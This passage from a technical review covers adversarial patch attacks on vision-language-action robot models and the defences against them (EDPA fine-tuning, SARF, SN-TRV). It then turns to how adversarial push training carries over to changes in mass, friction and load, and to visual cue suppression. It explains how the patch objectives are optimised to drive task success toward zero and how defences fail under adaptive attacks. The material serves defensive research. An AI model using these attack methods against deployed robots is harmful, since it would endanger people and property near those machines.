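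In 2022, Yanchao Sun and coauthors published a better search method, PA-AD, which learns which change in the robot's actions would harm its performance most, then looks for a false reading that causes that change. More recent work of this kind concerns VLAs and their input images.

### Patches of equal size with different objectives

For adversarial patches, the perturbation set is every pattern that fits in a small region of the camera image. Four attacks on VLAs search roughly this set but optimise different things:

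- UADA tries to make the predicted action as different as possible from the correct one.
- UPA targets only the three numbers that set the direction in which the gripper moves.
- EDPA ignores the actions and distorts the VLA's internal representation of the image, including how well it matches the instruction.
- AGSD draws attention to the patch in the part of the network that produces actions, and also distorts the representation.

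The objective used to compute a patch affects how far success falls, even for VLAs without any defence. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed patches on OpenVLA and tried them on a fine-tuned relative, OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 98% of LIBERO attempts without a patch. With six older objectives, including two versions of UADA, average success fell to between 41% and 69%, so a tester who had only those objectives would have taken 41% for the worst case. With a new objective that combines representation, attention and the match with the instruction, average success fell to under 6%.

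Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced EDPA together with a defence against it. They fine-tune only the visual encoder, the part of the VLA that turns an image into a list of vectors. Let E₀ be the original encoder, E the new one, v a clean image and v ⊕ δ the same image with a patch δ. The training loss is

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖².

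The first term preserves what the encoder does on clean images. The second trains it to represent a patched image as if the patch were not there. The patch keeps improving during training and restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one pattern. The encoder therefore trains on many patches, but all of them come from the EDPA objective.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced two defences, AGSD and SARF, in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. They report results for both on OpenVLA with patches that cover 5% of the image. The table averages the failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

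| Average failure rate | No defence | Fine-tuned against EDPA | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random noise patch | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning against EDPA lowers the failure rate by 34 percentage points under EDPA, 36 under UPA, 19 under UADA and about 3 under AGSD. Dividing the last three gains by the gain under EDPA gives transfer ratios of roughly 1.05, 0.56 and 0.10. The defence therefore carries over to some other objectives, but testing only UPA would have made the transfer look excellent.

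The four attacks looked almost interchangeable against the original policy, which failed at least 97% of the time on average under every optimised patch. Clear differences appeared only after retraining. Xu and colleagues' own results show that the ranking also changed. EDPA was the most harmful of their three attacks on every suite before fine-tuning, and UADA was the most harmful on every suite afterwards, though the two were practically tied on the Object suite (58.8% and 58.6%).

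Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collapse under AGSD happens because a manipulation task often depends on a few small regions of the image, such as the gripper and the object it should pick up, while the EDPA defence tries to restore the representation of the whole image. A patch could then do a lot of damage through an error that hardly affects the overall distance. This explanation seems plausible to me, and SARF partly tests it.

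### How SARF protects attention

When a VLA produces an action, attention weights set how much each region of the image contributes. These weights add up to 1, so a patch that receives most of the attention leaves little for the gripper and the target object.

SARF trains a copy of the VLA, called the student, to keep its attention where the original put it. The original, called the teacher, stays frozen and sees the clean image, while the student sees a perturbed version. Let P_T be the teacher's attention over the image regions and P_S the student's. The attention loss is the average, over all the attention weights that feed into actions, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence

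D(P_T, P_S) = ½ KL(P_T ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_S ‖ M), with M = ½(P_T + P_S),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D is zero when the two attention patterns are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

In an invented example, the teacher's attention is split 50% on the gripper, 40% on the bowl and 10% on the place where the patch will go. With the patch in view, the student's split is 10%, 10% and 80%, so the loss is about 0.28. If training brings the student's split back to 45%, 40% and 15%, the loss falls to about 0.003.

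Two other losses support this one. A feature loss prevents forgetting by keeping the student's vectors pointing in the same directions as the teacher's. A geometry loss preserves the similarities between pairs of image regions, with most weight on regions that matter for the instruction. SARF changes only the visual encoder, so the robot needs no extra computation when it runs.

Zhang and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and measured failure rates on the Spatial suite:

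| Version of SARF | No patch | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Without the attention loss | 14.2% | 44.6% | 87.5% |
| Without the geometry loss | 14.0% | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Without the feature loss | 31.6% | 34.9% | 37.2% |
| Attention loss only | 34.7% | 41.1% | 54.4% |

Without the attention loss, SARF does almost as badly under AGSD as the EDPA defence, which fails 90.2% of the time on this suite. Removing the feature loss instead more than doubles the failure rate when no patch is present, and AGSD then adds fewer than six percentage points.

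This supports the attention explanation for AGSD, an attack that mainly targets attention. It doesn't show why SARF also resists UADA, UPA and EDPA, because the ablation did not include those attacks.

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), by two of the SARF researchers, adds a fourth loss that makes the student's attention shift over time as the teacher's does. Its ablation also gives 87.5% failure without the attention loss, but this shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The ablation repeats several SARF figures exactly, including the margins of error, even though SARF's ablation covers only the Spatial suite and the results for VLAGuard's full version match averages over all four suites.

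### What the comparison between the defences leaves open

Zhang and colleagues do not state which patches the student saw during SARF training. VLAGuard offers a clue, since Yin and Zhang train on patches from the same attack they later test with. That attack uses AGSD's three main terms with the same weights and adds a term that makes the patch smoother.

If SARF's training followed the same approach, the AGSD row of the table measures how well SARF handles the attack it trained on, and the other rows measure transfer. SARF would then transfer very well, with gains of about 71 points under each of UADA and UPA and 73 under EDPA. Training against EDPA gave almost no protection against AGSD, so the transfer would go in only one direction, possibly because AGSD includes EDPA's kind of disruption and adds an attack on attention. All of this depends on an assumption about SARF's training data.

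The tests also differed in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues re-optimised AGSD against the finished SARF policy, so SARF's 28.6% was measured under an adaptive attack. They do not say whether they also re-optimised AGSD against the EDPA defence, or UADA, UPA and EDPA against SARF. If the AGSD patch that broke the EDPA defence was fixed, the defence failed against a patch not designed to defeat it. If the patch was re-optimised, part of the damage may come from the repeated search rather than the new objective.

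Apart from the AGSD results, the suite averages in the column for the EDPA defence match those of Xu and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. The SARF tests rotate patches by up to 30 degrees and change their size by up to 10%, which Xu and colleagues do not describe doing. The two perturbation sets may therefore differ slightly, though this probably does not explain the 68-point gap under AGSD.

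The adaptive test of SARF reused AGSD's objective. Tramèr and colleagues argued, for image classifiers, that an attack should be tailored to the defence. SARF protects attention, so it should be tested with a search that does not depend on attention. Re-optimising UADA against SARF would be an obvious place to start. Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by other groups as future work.

On a real robot arm, the EDPA defence transferred better. With a printed AGSD patch on the table, the original policy's average success over three tasks fell from 72.0% to 23.0%. The EDPA defence raised it to 40.7% and SARF to 65.0%:

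| Success with a printed AGSD patch | No defence | Fine-tuned against EDPA | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| Open drawer | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| Stack | 14% | 29% | 58% |

With 100 trials per task, a gain of almost 18 points is unlikely to be chance. The printed patch was a weaker attack than the simulated one, since the undefended robot still succeeded in almost a quarter of trials. A partial defence can make a visible difference against a weaker patch but almost none against one that causes failure every time. All three policies faced the same printed patch, so this was not an adaptive test.

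### Searching again after retraining

A defence can lose much of its apparent benefit even when the attacker keeps the same objective. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, measured this with EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT, which uses one camera above the table and another on the wrist. They tested each defended policy against fixed patches and then against adaptive patches optimised with the same number of steps.

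| Success with EDPA patches in both cameras | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned against EDPA on the same suite | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Defence moved from Spatial | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Defence moved from Spatial and Object (SN-TRV) | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

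The ordinary EDPA defence keeps most of its benefit on the Goal suite, but on Long its gain shrinks from 75 points under the fixed attack to 34 under the adaptive one. More than half of the measured improvement on Long was therefore specific to the old patches. Worst-case performance could be lower still, because the researchers optimised the patches for the two cameras separately, and optimising them together might produce a more harmful pair.

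The last two rows of the table concern a different kind of transfer, from one set of tasks to another. LIBERO researchers often fine-tune a separate copy of a VLA for each suite, and hardening every copy is expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead record how adversarial fine-tuning changed the visual encoder on one suite,

Δ = θ_robust − θ_original,

and add Δ to the encoder of a policy for another suite. The second policy needs no adversarial training of its own.

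Averaging the changes from two suites weakens them. The Spatial and Object changes point in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity 0.09), so they partly cancel, and their average has a length of 7.8, compared with a mean length of 10.6 for the originals. SN-TRV restores the length by multiplying the average by about 1.35. On Goal, this raised success under the fixed attack from 76.6% to 95.4%. Adding the two changes, equivalent to multiplying their average by 2, gave only 74.2% and also reduced success without a patch from 97.2% to 86.4%.

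Moving a defence to new tasks did not widen the range of attacks that it resists. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA, with Spatial and Object as the sources:

| Success after moving the defence with SN-TRV | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fine-tuning against EDPA | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| From SARF | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

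After transfer, the EDPA defence still fails under AGSD, while the SARF defence still resists both attacks. SN-TRV makes robustness easier to reuse, but the original search determines what the policy is robust to. On a real arm with printed EDPA patches, SN-TRV raised average success over four tasks from 20.3% to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from adversarial fine-tuning on the tasks themselves.

The two papers report different results for the original EDPA defence on OpenVLA. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports a 73.9% failure rate under EDPA on the Goal suite, while *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* reports a 60.4% success rate, or 39.6% failure. On Long, the failure rates are 91.2% and 72.4% respectively, and the later paper does not explain the change. Both papers report that the defence fails 97.2% of the time on Goal and 99.0% on Long under AGSD, so its lack of protection against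 AGSD does not depend on which EDPA figures are right.

### Why these failures do not count against the minimax guarantee

The minimax guarantee would cover AGSD, so the AGSD result does not prove that minimax training fails to generalise. Apart from small differences in rotation and size, all four attacks choose patterns from the same set, so a single robust value would apply to all of them. The EDPA-trained policy succeeded in about 34% of attempts under EDPA and 3% under AGSD. Any search gives only an upper bound on the robust value, so the policy's robust value was at most 3% all along, which the EDPA test did not reveal.

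The defence fell short of the minimax objective in two ways. It searched only for patches that distort the representation, and its loss measured distances between representations rather than task success. A better solution to the same minimax problem would have to address both.

There may also be no policy that does well against every patch of this size, in which case even a perfect minimax solution would have a low robust value and a more thorough search would not help much. SARF's results make this less likely, since its failure rate stays between 26% and 29% under all four optimised attacks, compared with 23.5% without a patch. But these results cover only particular patches, and another objective could do to SARF what AGSD did to the EDPA defence. A certificate like CertVLA's avoids this problem because it does not depend on the attacker's objective.

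Without a certificate, testers can at least combine results from the attacks they have. The papers discussed here report a separate average for each attack, so readers can't tell whether different patches break the policy in different starting layouts. A stricter measure would be to count a layout as a success only if the policy succeeds there under every attack. SARF's combined failure rate would then be at least 28.6%, and higher if UADA or EDPA defeats it in layouts where AGSD does not.

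## When training against pushes also covers changes in mass, friction and load

A robot carrying extra weight can move exactly as an unloaded robot does when pushed. In that case, the weight is nothing new to a policy trained against those pushes, even though mass and pushes count as different perturbation families. This is the clearest way robustness can carry over from one family to another, and for simple machines one can calculate how much carries over.

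### Rewriting extra mass as a push

Suppose a policy drives a cart of mass m along a level track by applying a force F. If someone adds a mass Δ, Newton's second law for the acceleration a becomes

(m + Δ)a = F.

Moving Δa to the other side gives

ma = F − Δa.

This is the equation of the original cart with an added force −Δa, which opposes the acceleration. The loaded cart and the pushed cart go through the same positions at the same speeds, so a policy that observes only those gives the same commands in both cases. If the reward depends only on the motion and the commands, the returns are equal too.

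If the perturbation set contains every force of up to D newtons, including forces that vary with the cart's motion, it also covers an added mass Δ as long as |Δa| ≤ D for the whole attempt, where a is the cart's acceleration. With D = 20 N and Δ = 4 kg, this holds for accelerations of up to 5 m/s². Accelerating a 10 kg cart that fast with the load takes 70 N, so the condition always holds if the motor is weaker than that. The policy's return with the load is then at least its robust value over the pushes.

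But a training set can easily leave out the pushes that matter. The force −Δa changes direction when the cart brakes, so a set of constant pushes, or of pushes from one side, doesn't contain it. The force from a load also counts toward the same limit as real pushes, so a 4 kg load accelerating at 3 m/s² uses 12 of the 20 N and leaves 8 N for real pushes. If the robot has to hold its load up, the set needs vertical forces as well. A 4 kg load weighs about 39 N, almost twice the limit, even when the robot stands still.

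A change in friction also acts like an added force where surfaces slide. Raising the friction coefficient by 0.1 under a sliding 10 kg object adds about 10 N against the motion. On a walking robot this force acts at the feet, so the adversary has to be able to push there, because pushing the torso is not equivalent to making a foot slip.

Glare on the camera or a reworded instruction does not change the equation of motion. These changes act through the policy's commands, and a later section covers when sensing errors can be rewritten as action errors. A new goal changes the reward, which no push does. Training against pushes also fails to cover some mechanical changes because the forces are too large. A wall exerts whatever force it takes to stop the cart, and a dead motor is equivalent to a force that cancels everything the motor does. An adversary strong enough to imitate these could prevent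 the robot from doing its task at all.

### What control theory guarantees

A fixed force limit suits pushes better than loads, because the force from an extra mass grows with the acceleration. Control engineers often bound a ratio instead. Let w be the disturbance force over time and z the resulting acceleration, and measure the size ‖·‖ of each by squaring it, summing over time and taking the square root. The disturbance gain γ is the smallest number for which ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ always holds. (For a linear system, this is the H∞ norm mentioned earlier.) Suppose that an unmodelled load pushes back with a force of size at most δ‖z‖, and that an outside push d acts as well. Then

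‖z‖ ≤ γ(δ‖z‖ + ‖d‖), so ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖d‖ / (1 − γδ) if γδ < 1.

A controller with disturbance gain γ remains stable under every model error whose gain is below 1/γ, whatever causes the error, so a controller with a lower gain tolerates larger errors. This is a simple form of the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966.

For the cart, an extra mass has δ = |Δ|. Suppose the controller pulls the 10 kg cart towards a target like a well-damped spring. Each newton of disturbance then produces at most 0.1 m/s² of acceleration, so the theorem guarantees stability for any load under 10 kg. It also covers loads that slosh or swing, provided they push back no harder than a fixed load under 10 kg would. The theorem's limit can be stricter than necessary, since this particular controller would be stable with a fixed load of any mass. Stability means only that the motion stays bounded, so a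 stable robot can still fail at its task.

Pinto and colleagues took the idea for robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) from this branch of control theory. But RARL limits the size of the adversary's forces and does not bound γ, so the theorem does not carry over to it. A later variant, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, derives stability guarantees from a gain of this kind, as *UACER* (2025) notes in a review of attempts to stabilise RARL.

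Doing well under random disturbances does not guarantee that a controller will tolerate changes in mass, friction or load. By the 1970s, engineers knew that the optimal controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost tolerates large errors in motor strength if it can measure the full state. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (John Doyle, 1978) showed that when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, it is not guaranteed to tolerate even small errors.

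Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. The optimal controller has a feedback gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and an estimator gain g = 2 + √(4 + σ), where q is the weight on state errors in the cost and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbance relative to the measurement noise. If the real motor is k times as strong as the model's, stability requires

1 + (1 − k)fg > 0, or k < 1 + 1/(fg).

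With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and a motor just over 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable, even though the controller is optimal for the noise in its model. A policy with the best possible average return under random pushes could in principle be just as fragile to a change in mass, though it need not be.

Feedback also involves a trade-off between slow and fast disturbances. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, so that S = 0.1 is a tenfold reduction. Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral, from 1945, applies to linear systems that are stable without feedback and respond weakly enough at high frequencies:

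∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0.

Reducing disturbances tenfold from 0 to 10 radians per second contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to the integral. If the motors do nothing useful above 33 radians per second, the controller must offset this by amplifying disturbances between 10 and 33 by a typical factor of 2.7. For a machine that falls over without control, the integral is positive, so the same reduction requires even more amplification.

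A policy that has learned to resist slow forces, such as a steady load, may therefore become more sensitive to quick ones, such as the impact of a foot. A tester who groups the two together because both are forces on the body could miss this added sensitivity. Bode's result doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, but near a steady posture they behave roughly like linear controllers.

### From forces to mass and friction in simulation

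RARL was an early large test of the rewriting argument with neural networks. Its adversary can pull on the hopper's foot, both of the walker's feet, the half-cheetah's torso and feet, or the middle of a pole that the policy has to balance. Pinto and colleagues trained every policy at a single mass and friction, then measured average reward as they varied torso mass (pole mass for the pendulum) and friction. The RARL policies held up better than ordinary ones under each change, and also under most combinations of the two on the hopper and half-cheetah.

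The forces that the adversary learned support the explanation that changes in mass and friction can be rewritten as forces. When the hopper's foot is on the ground, the adversary pulls against gravity and reduces friction. The policy therefore learns to control something like a lighter robot on a more slippery floor, although the mass and the friction coefficient stay fixed during training.

Some of the gain may have another source, since RARL also raised clean performance on two of the robots:

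| Reward of the best policy, no disturbance | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best half-cheetah and walker policies already performed 7% and 8% better at their original mass. The best hopper policy did not, although hopper policies did perform better on average across all 50 runs. The experiment also lacked a domain-randomization baseline that applied random forces of the same size.

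Later researchers have mostly criticised how RARL trains. To address the convergence problems described earlier, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) introduces a gentler adversary that becomes more rational as training goes on. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) adds that RARL has no explicit model of risk, so it may not avoid catastrophic events. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), a robust version of Q-learning earned more reward than RARL and varied less during training, though the test was a small taxi game. These papers suggest that repeating RARL's training may not produce an equally good policy, but they don't contradict the results on mass and friction.

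Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (ARPL), included the random baseline that RARL lacked. ARPL chooses perturbations by following the gradient that makes the policy's commands larger, on the theory that large commands tend to destabilise a robot. It perturbs either the robot's state or physical parameters such as mass and friction, which stay within 50% of their normal values. The random baseline perturbs the same quantities without using the gradient.

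Policies trained with adversarial or random perturbations both did much better than ordinary ones on a grid of masses and friction coefficients. The adversarial policies generally earned somewhat more reward than the random ones, but Mandlekar and colleagues concluded that the benefit of searching for adversarial perturbations was unclear. They also picked the best of 15 training runs for each method because the results varied so much. Both kinds of policy had already trained on changing physical parameters, so the grid gives little evidence about whether training against pushes prepares a policy for changes in mass. It does show that random variation can compete with adversarial search.

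In a separate pendulum test, adversarial training on state perturbations worked best at the perturbation frequencies used in training, but training on random perturbations worked better when adversarial perturbations were more frequent than in training. Under random perturbations, the adversarially trained policy was far more robust at every frequency.

ARPL also offers a possible reason for transfer. A controller that already works near its limits has little force left to deal with a heavier body, so policies that use less effort should be more robust. Adversarially trained policies used less effort than ordinary ones on the pendulum (0.015 against 1.413) and the walker (8.7 against 15.2). But they used slightly more on the half-cheetah and about twice as much on the hopper, so lower effort can't be the whole explanation.

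### An adversary with a share of the controls

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give the adversary partial control of the robot's own motors. In one variant, the adversary takes over completely with probability α at each step, which resembles a sudden push. In the other, the robot executes a blend

(1 − α)a + αā,

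where a is the policy's command and ā is the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a change in mass, since a heavier robot behaves as if something were pushing against it.

The range of cart masses that the blend covers depends on the throttle. With commands from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1, the value Tessler and colleagues chose for their main tests, the adversary can lower a full-throttle command from 1 to 0.8, which has the same effect as making the cart 25% heavier. It can't raise the command above 1, so it can't imitate a lighter cart. At half throttle, the blend covers carts from about 9% lighter to 43% heavier. A policy that often drives its motors to the limit therefore gets less protection against changes in mass than one that doesn't.

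Tessler and colleagues trained the policies at one mass, then tested them at other masses without an adversary. They used the hopper's results at these other masses to choose α and the other settings, so the masses were not truly unseen for the hopper. The other simulated robots reused the hopper's settings and are a fairer test. On most of them, both variants beat ordinary training, with and without perturbations. The takeover variant did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum, possibly because the settings didn't suit it or because a strong adversary makes balancing a pole impossible.

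Two of Tessler and colleagues' findings fit the rewriting argument poorly. The takeover variant gave steadier results than the blend on the hopper's mass test, although the blend should have matched extra mass more closely. And most of the blend's benefit remained when the adversary affected only the learning updates and never moved the robot. They suggest that the method works partly as regularisation, meaning it steers training towards simpler or smoother policies. That could help against many kinds of change, but it wouldn't provide limits that can be calculated, as they can for the cart. A different robust method, in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later matched or beat action-robust training on both average and worst-case return.

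Random forces can also replace random masses in training. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes a method that keeps the simulator's mass and friction fixed and adds a new random force to each joint or other degree of freedom at every step. This leaves only 7 to 13 force ranges to tune, depending on the task. The method aims to vary the training states enough to include those of the real robot. This is a looser idea than rewriting a change in mass or friction as a force, because noise that averages to zero almost never resembles a steady load.

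Some policies also tolerate changes in mass without any of this training. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a policy for a four-legged robot was trained with fixed dynamics. In simulation, it still coped with larger modelling errors than earlier researchers had included in their randomized training, and it also worked on the physical robot. So when a push-trained robot can carry a heavy load, the pushes may have contributed little to that ability.

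### Pushes from the wrong side

Shi and colleagues' attacks on walking robots show how little the benefit of training against one kind of push can carry over to another. They first tested a simple controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, which walked on flat ground in simulation at 0.4 m/s without seeing its surroundings. A learned adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, but only towards one side. It made the robot fall every time, while four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

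Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the controller on these attacks and trained a new adversary that could push towards either side. The robot fell again, and the new adversary mostly pushed in the direction that the earlier attacks had not used. In a related experiment, they let the adversary choose the direction. It pushed the robot to the left, and fine-tuning made the robot better at resisting leftward pushes but not rightward ones. A second round of attack and fine-tuning made it better at resisting rightward pushes too.

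This is what we would expect from the cart. Training only on pushes to the left, whatever their size, doesn't cover pushes to the right. One-sided training would also cover extra mass poorly, because a walking body sways both ways and the force equivalent to the extra mass reverses with every sway.

A stronger controller did much better. It came from a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and already handled rough ground and pushes well. Shi and colleagues allowed three kinds of attack: false readings of the body's tilt of up to 3°, misleading speed and turning commands, and forces of up to 15 N on the feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. Within these limits, no single kind could make the robot fall, but any two together could, so testing one kind at a time would have missed the weakness.

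The researchers fine-tuned this controller in simulation, replacing the usual random perturbations with the learned attack 5% of the time. New adversaries trained against the fine-tuned controller failed to make it fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator added disturbances by hand. Another search might still find an attack that succeeds. In ordinary walking, fine-tuning changed the average speed-tracking error by less than 0.01 m/s on all four simulated terrains.

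The real robot also walked on a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress. It quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the fine-tuned one. Forces on the feet reasonably approximate a slippery floor, so this looks like transfer from pushes to friction. But Shi and colleagues only demonstrate it and don't report success rates.

In another test, a policy trained with random forces of up to 100 N, changing five times a second, withstood larger pushes than one trained without them, but a learned adversary with the same force limit still defeated it. Fine-tuning the policy on the adversary's attacks let it withstand even larger pushes.

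### Humanoids on real ground

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates on real ground for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The adversary falsifies the robot's readings of its own body and its map of the ground. It also changes the policy's commands, the stiffness and damping of the joint control, and the motor torques. A heavier body or a worn motor would have effects similar to a change in torque.

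The adversary also has to choose when to attack. It maximises

E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ Σ bₜ,

where R rewards falls, tilting and wobbling, bₜ is 1 if the adversary attacks at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of an attack. In simulation, it mostly left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot began to climb stairs. The price matters for clean performance. Policies that trained against nonstop attacks became overcautious, and as the attack limits grew they did worse in undisturbed simulation than policies with domain randomization. With selective attacks, clean performance fell more slowly.

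For the comparison on real ground, the randomized policy had trained with the same kinds and sizes of perturbation, drawn at random. Each policy made 20 attempts per terrain:

| Success on real terrain | Domain randomization | Critical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all 100 attempts, success rises from 64% to 90%, far more than chance would explain. The simulated tests had already included slopes and stairs, so the results on gravel, sand and grass are better evidence of performance on unfamiliar ground. On these three together, success rises from 73% to 92%, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.

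The adversarial policy may have had more training than the randomized one. It started from a policy that had already learned to walk, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the randomized policy received as many extra updates.

The training perturbations also resemble the real ones more than their names suggest. When a foot sinks into sand, the ground is lower than the robot's map shows, and the adversary had shifted and stretched that map in training. The map also often missed thin ridges where terrains joined, and these tripped the randomized policy but rarely the adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues also penalised the policy for reacting differently to mirror-image situations. Learning to resist a push from the left should therefore help it resist one from the right, which the simple ANYmal controller could not do.

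In simulation, testing only with random perturbations would have missed most of the difference between the methods. Under random perturbations, the randomized policies succeeded 94.4% of the time and the adversarially trained ones 97.4%. Under the learned attack, the rates were 0% and 95.7%.

### Estimating the force instead of searching for it

A policy can also use the rewriting argument while it runs. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, write the G1's equation of motion as

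M(q)v̇ + C(q, v)v + g(q) = τₘ + τₑ,

where q is the robot's position and posture, v its velocities, M its inertia, C the effects of its own movement, g gravity and τₘ the forces from its motors. Everything else goes into τₑ, including pushes, payloads, friction and errors in the assumed masses. This is the cart's −Δa term for a whole body. The robot needs no force sensors, because it can estimate τₑ by comparing how its momentum changes with how it should change. The policy receives the estimate as an extra input.

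ADAPT trains with forces that increase in strength on a curriculum. It doesn't search for the worst forces, so it is not adversarial training. The baseline had the same network design and training but no force estimate, so the comparison isolates the value of the estimate. Training used forces of up to 40 N on the torso. In simulated tests at 60 N, a larger perturbation of the same kind, ADAPT kept closer to the commanded speed and drifted less than the baseline.

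The test with hand loads comes closer to testing a different kind of perturbation. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues pulled one hand down with 10 to 40 N. On the real robot, they hung weights of 1 to 4 kg from it, the heaviest of which was outside the training distribution. The baseline sagged towards the loaded side and drifted more as the load grew, while ADAPT leaned the other way and walked straighter. The simulated force and the real weight had similar effects, as expected, because the hand accelerates little during steady walking and the load therefore acts almost entirely through its weight. Lyu and colleagues ran only three real trials for each combination of policy, load and speed.

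However, the estimate is slow. It closes the gap to the true force at a rate of 3 per second, so by the end of a 0.2-second push it has reached only about 45% of the true value, and a filter that removes sensor noise delays it further. A faster estimate would pass on more noise. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the lag for sudden pushes and foot impacts. ADAPT's advantage should therefore be largest for steady loads and smallest for the sudden shoves used in push training.

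*TACT-ful* (Ly, Dang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid with random virtual loads and tested it with real masses attached to its body. During training, a virtual spring and damper pulled on a point near the pelvis or in front of the arms, and the reward allowed the robot to give way a little. The baseline had neither this training nor the new method's rewards and inputs for choosing footholds.

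| Success in simulation | Baseline | With virtual loads and foothold training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terrain, no payload | 52% | 70% |
| 10 kg at the wrist | 50% | 65% |
| 15 kg at the pelvis | 38% | 50% |
| 20 kg at the pelvis | 35% | 37% |

Ly and colleagues conclude that the training improves robustness to loads of up to about 15 kg at the pelvis. But the new policy was already 18 points ahead without a payload, and every payload reduced its lead, so better footholds could explain the whole advantage. If the terrain was comparable across the table's rows, the new policy lost 20 points under a 15 kg load, while the baseline lost only 14.

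The size of the virtual loads may be the reason. The spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m and a nominal stretch of up to 0.4 m, so it pulls with up to about 80 N, the weight of roughly 8 kg. A 15 kg mass weighs 147 N even when the robot is standing still, well above the forces the policy was trained against.

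## How hardening against one visual change can weaken a policy against another

Training against pushes can prepare a robot for extra mass because both act through the same equation of motion, but visual changes share no such equation. Glare mostly spoils colour, blur spoils outlines, and a moved camera shifts everything in the image. Retraining under one of these changes teaches a policy to rely less on the cue that the change corrupts. This effect, cue suppression, does harm only in situations where the robot needs that cue.

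An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A policy estimates the position of a bowl from its colour and its outline, and in ordinary light each cue has an independent random error with a variance of 1 cm². The estimate gives weight w to colour and 1 − w to the outline. The weight with the smallest average squared error is

w = σ²_outline / (σ²_colour + σ²_outline),

which is 1/2 in ordinary light. If retraining takes place under glare that raises the variance of the colour cue to 9, the best weight drops to 1/10.

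| Average squared error in cm² (invented) | Original policy, w = 1/2 | Retrained policy, w = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Glare (colour variance 9) | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| Blur (outline variance 9) | 2.50 | 7.30 |

Retraining cuts the error under glare by almost two thirds but nearly triples it under blur. This happens even when the glare is random rather than chosen by an adversary. A policy could avoid the problem by detecting which cue is unreliable in each image and adjusting w accordingly, but that is harder to learn than a fixed weight.

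### A robot arm that stopped using colour

The clearest robot example comes from the spotlight experiments of Watanabe and colleagues. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, in the ordinary way and then again on images with randomly altered colours. The hue could shift by up to 180° in either direction, which covers the whole colour wheel. Saturation and brightness also varied widely, and contrast and sharpness varied a little. In simulation, this looked like an excellent defence:

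| SmolVLA success in simulation | Normal light | Worst lamp found | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, ordinary training | 81.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial, random colours | 79.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object, ordinary training | 89.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object, random colours | 89.8% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
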